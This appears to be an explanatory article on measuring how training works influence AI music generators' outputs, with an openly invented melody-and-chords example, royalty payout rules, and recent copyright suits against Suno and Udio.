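Nik Khah tested how strongly the number of copies of a sentence affects a model by comparing two families of language models with different training data. If copies matter, a sentence that is more frequent in one family's corpus should be easier for that family's models to predict. Comparing both models on the same sentence cancels out most differences in how easy sentences are to predict. Among sentences from the same novel, the correlation for models with about 7 billion parameters had the expected sign but was only −0.08, where −1 would be a perfect relation, so the number of copies explained less than 1% of the variation.

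Repetition seems to have a clear effect only above roughly 1,000 copies. Sentences with that many copies were famous lines, so Nik Khah could not separate the effect of the copies from whatever else makes a line famous. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, and larger ones may memorize more from fewer copies. Still, a sentence with 100 copies in the corpus may have had very little effect on the model.

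A count of zero does not rule out a work as the origin either. Hacohen and colleagues point out that a model can learn a work's content from adaptations without training on the work itself. In the opening case, the corpus might contain ten cover versions of the song but not its original recording. A search for the melody could find all ten covers, which a search for the recording would miss.

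## Reaching a finding and using it in royalty and infringement disputes

To decide whether the eight bars borrow something distinctive, an analyst needs both a work count and a measure of influence.

### Four possible results

The best way to measure a work's influence is to remove it and all its versions from the training data, retrain the model, and measure how the output changes. If retraining takes too much compute, the analyst has to rely on attribution scores that have passed a check for score collapse. In the table, "concentrated" means one work has a much larger effect than any other.

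| Independent works with the material | Influence | Likely reading | Rival explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Concentrated | The output borrows distinctive content from that work | The influence comes from another feature of the work, or an older work contains the same material | Measure influence on a version of the output without the material, and search older music |
| Few | Spread out | The model arrived at the material from general patterns | Unrecognised copies of one work share the influence | Group the copies and remove them all together |
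| Many | Concentrated | The work affects the output through something else, such as its drum sound | The model learned this common material mainly from one heavily duplicated work | Check the work's rank for unrelated outputs, and for a version of this output without the material |
| Many | Spread out | The material is a common building block | A loose description hides an unusual detail or combination | Count a stricter description, and count the combination |

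Results are hardest to interpret when a rare element has no clear source or a common element seems to have one. For example, a model might learn the twelve-bar blues mainly from 500 copies of one famous recording. That recording would have influenced the output, which could matter under a contract that pays for influence, but the twelve-bar form would still be common property.

There is no natural boundary between "few" and "many", and courts have not set one. An analyst should choose the boundary before counting, because afterwards it is easy to pick one that gives the result a client wants.

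### The melody and the chords, with invented numbers

Suppose the training corpus contains 1,000,000 works. A melody search finds the tune of the eight bars in 23 files, all versions of the top-ranked song, so the tune's work count is 1. The chord progression occurs in 30,000 works.

The developer retrains the model five times without the song's 23 files and five times without 23 random files. The analyst writes several versions of the eight bars with new melodies over the same chords, and several with the same melody over new chords. The table shows how much more the loss rises when the model is retrained without the song's files than without random files. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.03.

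| Music tested | Extra loss per token |
|---|---|
| The original eight bars | 0.40 |
| Same chords, new melodies | 0.02 |
| Same melody, new chords | 0.36 |

The song strongly affects the melody but has no measurable effect on the chords. Removing any one of the next ten songs in the ranking doesn't measurably affect the chords either. The melody therefore occurs in few works and has concentrated influence, while the chords occur in many and have spread-out influence.

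If the developer had removed only the original recording and left the 22 other versions, the loss might have risen by just 0.01, and the melody would have looked like something the model put together from general patterns.

The analyst still needs to check the rival explanations. A search of 200,000 published songs and hymns from outside the corpus finds no match for the melody. If those works are a random sample, the analyst can be 95% confident that the melody occurs in no more than about 15 songs per million. The chords still match 900 works, even when the rhythm and the spacing of the notes must also be the same.

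Based on these numbers, the analyst could report that the model drew the melody from the song and that the chords are a common building block. If the outside search had found the melody in 40 independent hymns, the model would still have learned it from the song, but it would not be distinctive.

Few developers would retrain a large commercial model dozens of times for one dispute. In practice, the evidence would more likely come from a smaller model or from attribution scores, and would justify a weaker finding.

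### Paying for what copyright leaves free

In July 2026, McBrearty objected that the music industry may be building a way to pay for material that copyright leaves free. An influence score can reflect a style, chord progression, drum pattern or general palette of sounds, all of which a human songwriter can use without paying anyone.

McBrearty compares attribution tools with Content ID, YouTube's system for finding copyrighted recordings in uploaded videos. Content ID directs a lot of money, but a match is not a finding of infringement. Content ID at least matches one recording with another, whereas an influence score may not correspond to anything a listener could identify.

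The objection applies more to some types of score than to others. Payments based on actual removal would give each of 1,000 songs with the same chords close to nothing, while payments based on cosines could give each of them as much as a sole source would get. Many tools use cosines, so the concern is realistic.

One reply is that payment can be based on a contract. McBrearty accepts that companies can agree to pay for almost anything, including influence that copyright does not cover. But such an agreement binds only the companies that sign it, so it gives no claim to independent artists outside it. It also does not protect a user whose track copies a melody, even if the platform has paid every attribution fee.

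Another reply is that a rights holder can deserve payment for a recording's contribution to training, whether or not any output resembles it. A developer that trains on a song copies the whole recording, including the parts that copyright protects. Whether the law requires payment for that copying is a separate dispute.

### Dividing the money

*Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) develops the second argument into a royalty model called Generative Content ID. Streaming services such as Spotify pool their revenue and pay each rights holder according to its share of all streams. The proposed system would treat a generated track as indirectly consuming its training data and divide revenue according to each training recording's estimated influence on the track.

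Deng and colleagues report that gradient-based scores agreed reasonably well with the results of retraining. They consider similarity a poor basis for royalties because it misses the broader contribution of most recordings. That conclusion is sound if royalties are meant to pay for training, but leaving out the broader contribution may be an advantage if they are meant to compensate for copying.

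They also simulated income under different payout rules and found that the rule strongly affected how unequal incomes were. An invented example shows why this matters for common material. Suppose an output earns €1 for rights holders. The song in the opening case has an influence score of 40, and 1,000 ballads with the same chords score 0.06 each.

| Payout rule | The song | All 1,000 ballads together |
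|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the scores | €0.40 | €0.60 |
| In proportion, but only for the ten highest scores | €0.99 | €0.01 |
| Equal shares for all 1,001 | €0.001 | €0.999 |

The scores are the same in each row, but the ballads receive anywhere from 1% to almost all of the money. Better attribution would not settle which rule is right, because that depends on whether the parties want to pay for common material at all.

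#### A general payment for training

Han and colleagues suggest a way to separate the two purposes. The global part of a score measures how much the whole model depends on a recording, so they consider it closer to a general payment for training than to a royalty on one output. Legal scholars have proposed such general payments, including a lump sum based on an AI provider's revenue. European authors' societies have instead asked for payment when a work influences an output, but nobody has yet specified what would establish that influence.

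The distinction is useful, but a company should not divide its licence money according to the measured shares, because they depend on the attribution method. For one music model, the global level made up most of TracIn's scores but very little of TRAK's. A company following these shares would put most of its licence money into the general fund if it used TracIn and almost none if it used TRAK.

Global scores are also a doubtful way to divide the general fund among recordings, because they depend on which outputs the analyst includes. A fixed fee per work would be simpler and need no attribution, but it would ignore how much each work contributed. Paying per work rather than per file would also avoid rewarding someone for uploading the same recording many times.

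### What companies have built and bought

Some companies already share revenue without tracing each output to its sources. According to McBrearty, the audio company ElevenLabs shares revenue with artists whose catalogues train its model, and the music service LANDR similarly pays pro rata. Suno has a licence from Warner, and Boisvert (2026) reports in *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* that it is now training on licensed recordings under that partnership.

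Sureel's tool goes further by scanning finished tracks and estimating whose work shaped them. Warner, which bought the company, owns many of the recordings that could earn payments. McBrearty compares this conflict of interest to a team owning the referee, and it gives other rights holders good reason to want independent tests.

One such test would use new tracks that share only stock chords and drum patterns with a label's catalogue. If the tool still assigned that label a large share, the label would be paid for common material. A second set of tracks could contain disguised versions of rare melodies from the same catalogue, to check that the tool does not score everything low. McBrearty complains that trade coverage of these systems discusses influence and revenue splits without asking whether copyright protects what they measure.

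Sony has published more evidence about its research, but its music study did not test whether unlearning could separate a rare melody from common chords. Its later retraining tests used images.

Computation is also a problem for daily use. According to McBrearty, the streaming service Deezer receives tens of thousands of fully AI-generated tracks a day. Sony's music study needed roughly 40 GPU-hours per output. At that rate, attributing 20,000 tracks a day would occupy about 33,000 GPUs around the clock. A commercial system would need a method that uses much less computation, probably with more approximation.

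Han and colleagues describe a proposal by Fabio Morreale and colleagues that avoids much of the estimation. Users choose reference songs when they generate music, and the system credits those songs. This clearly records what the user asked for, but does not cover what the model learned from other recordings during training.

### What the current lawsuits decide

#### GEMA's case against Suno

In Germany, the collecting society GEMA won a case against Suno on 31 July 2026. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) explains that the case concerned the compositions of six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", and that Suno did not dispute having trained on them. GEMA prompted the model with each song's title, lyrics and musical style, repeated identical prompts between 4 and 176 times, and documented the most similar outputs.

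The Munich court concluded from these outputs that the model had memorised the songs. It held Suno responsible rather than the person who wrote the prompts, which it considered simple and open-ended. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* says the outputs largely matched the originals in melody, harmony and rhythm.

Repeating a prompt many times can make a weak resemblance look impressive. If each output had a 1% chance of an accidental match, 176 attempts would produce at least one match 83% of the time. Chance is a poor explanation for nearly complete songs, but it could matter for a short phrase like the "Shape of You" hook.

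Because the prompts include the lyrics, matching words are not evidence of memorisation. Matching rhythm is limited evidence, since some of the rhythm follows from the words. A matching melody is much stronger evidence, especially if a model that never trained on the song produces different tunes from the same prompt.

GEMA could make its case without attribution scores because nobody disputed the training and the resemblance was plain. The eight bars match only in places, so influence measurements would add more in that case.

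The court ordered Suno to stop using the six songs, disclose the extent of the infringement and pay damages, which it has not yet set. It applied US law to the training in the United States and rejected Suno's fair use defence. Simmons & Simmons note that the judgment is not final. GEMA also won a case against OpenAI over song lyrics in November 2025, and OpenAI has appealed.

Results may differ between models. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the English High Court found no memorisation in the image model it considered. That case is also under appeal, so it is too early to treat either approach as settled European law.

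#### The US cases against Suno and Udio

A US ruling on whether Suno's training was fair use is unlikely before the second half of 2027. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) gives deadlines of 28 January 2027 for the first expert reports and 22 June 2027 for motions that could decide the case without a trial.

That case covers 560 recordings. In August 2026, Judge F. Dennis Saylor allowed Universal and Sony to add a claim that Suno had bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*. He refused to let them add 61,026 more recordings.

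The labels have filed a second suit against Suno over 60,202 recordings. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) summarises Suno's October response, in which Suno admits that it built its models by showing a program millions of recordings to derive statistical patterns. Suno argues that this was fair use and has asked the court to pause the second suit until there is a fair use ruling in the first.

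Sony's litigation against Udio has followed a similar course. In April 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein let Sony pursue its claim that Udio had bypassed YouTube's protection, as Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator’s Dismissal Bid* (2026) reports. He later kept the case at 333 works, so Sony filed another suit in July over 30,117 recordings.

Sony said it identified the extra recordings after gaining access to Udio's training data, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings*. Such access can show that a song was in the data, but not that any output borrowed from it.

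MLex's *US judge sustains DMCA circumvention claim against Udio by independent musicians* (2026) reports that Judge Hellerstein dismissed the musicians' claim that Udio infringed by preparing a derivative work, but allowed them to amend it. Their claim that Udio bypassed access controls can proceed.

These cases may do little to clarify how courts should treat common material in an output. The claims about YouTube concern how the companies obtained recordings. Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future* explains that the labels also argue that generated music competes with the recordings used for training, but a ballad made entirely of stock chords and phrases could compete for listeners without copying anything distinctive.

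### What an attribution report should disclose

A reader can judge a finding only if the report explains which outputs it covers and how the analyst selected them. Unclear scope has already caused difficulty in the music publishers' lawsuit against Anthropic over song lyrics. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* describes the judge's frustration at an October 2026 hearing over the lack of clear answers about the categories of AI output at issue.

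| Part of the report | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Unit | The exact bars and musical element, the prompt, the number of outputs generated and the rule for choosing among them |
| Corpus | Its size, dates and genres, the training stages it covers, and any outside collection the analyst searched |
| Work count | Raw matches, independent works after grouping copies, the grouping rule and its estimated error rate |
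| Method | The software and settings, whether scores keep their magnitude, and which outputs the analyst used to correct them |
| Checks | Correlations with scores for unrelated outputs, results on cases with known sources, and any methods that disagreed |
| Retraining evidence | The model, the files removed, the number of runs and the effect of removing random files |
| Uncertainty | A range for each estimate, and the rival explanations that remain plausible |

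The analyst should also keep every list of matches so an opposing expert can check whether two works treated as independent are versions of one song.

A single percentage leaves out most of this information. In the opening case, whose figures are invented, "40% from this song" could mean a share of the scores, the payments or the music. It would be clearer to report that the melody has one known source, that removing the source's 23 files made each token of the eight bars about a third less probable, and that the chords occur in 30,000 works.
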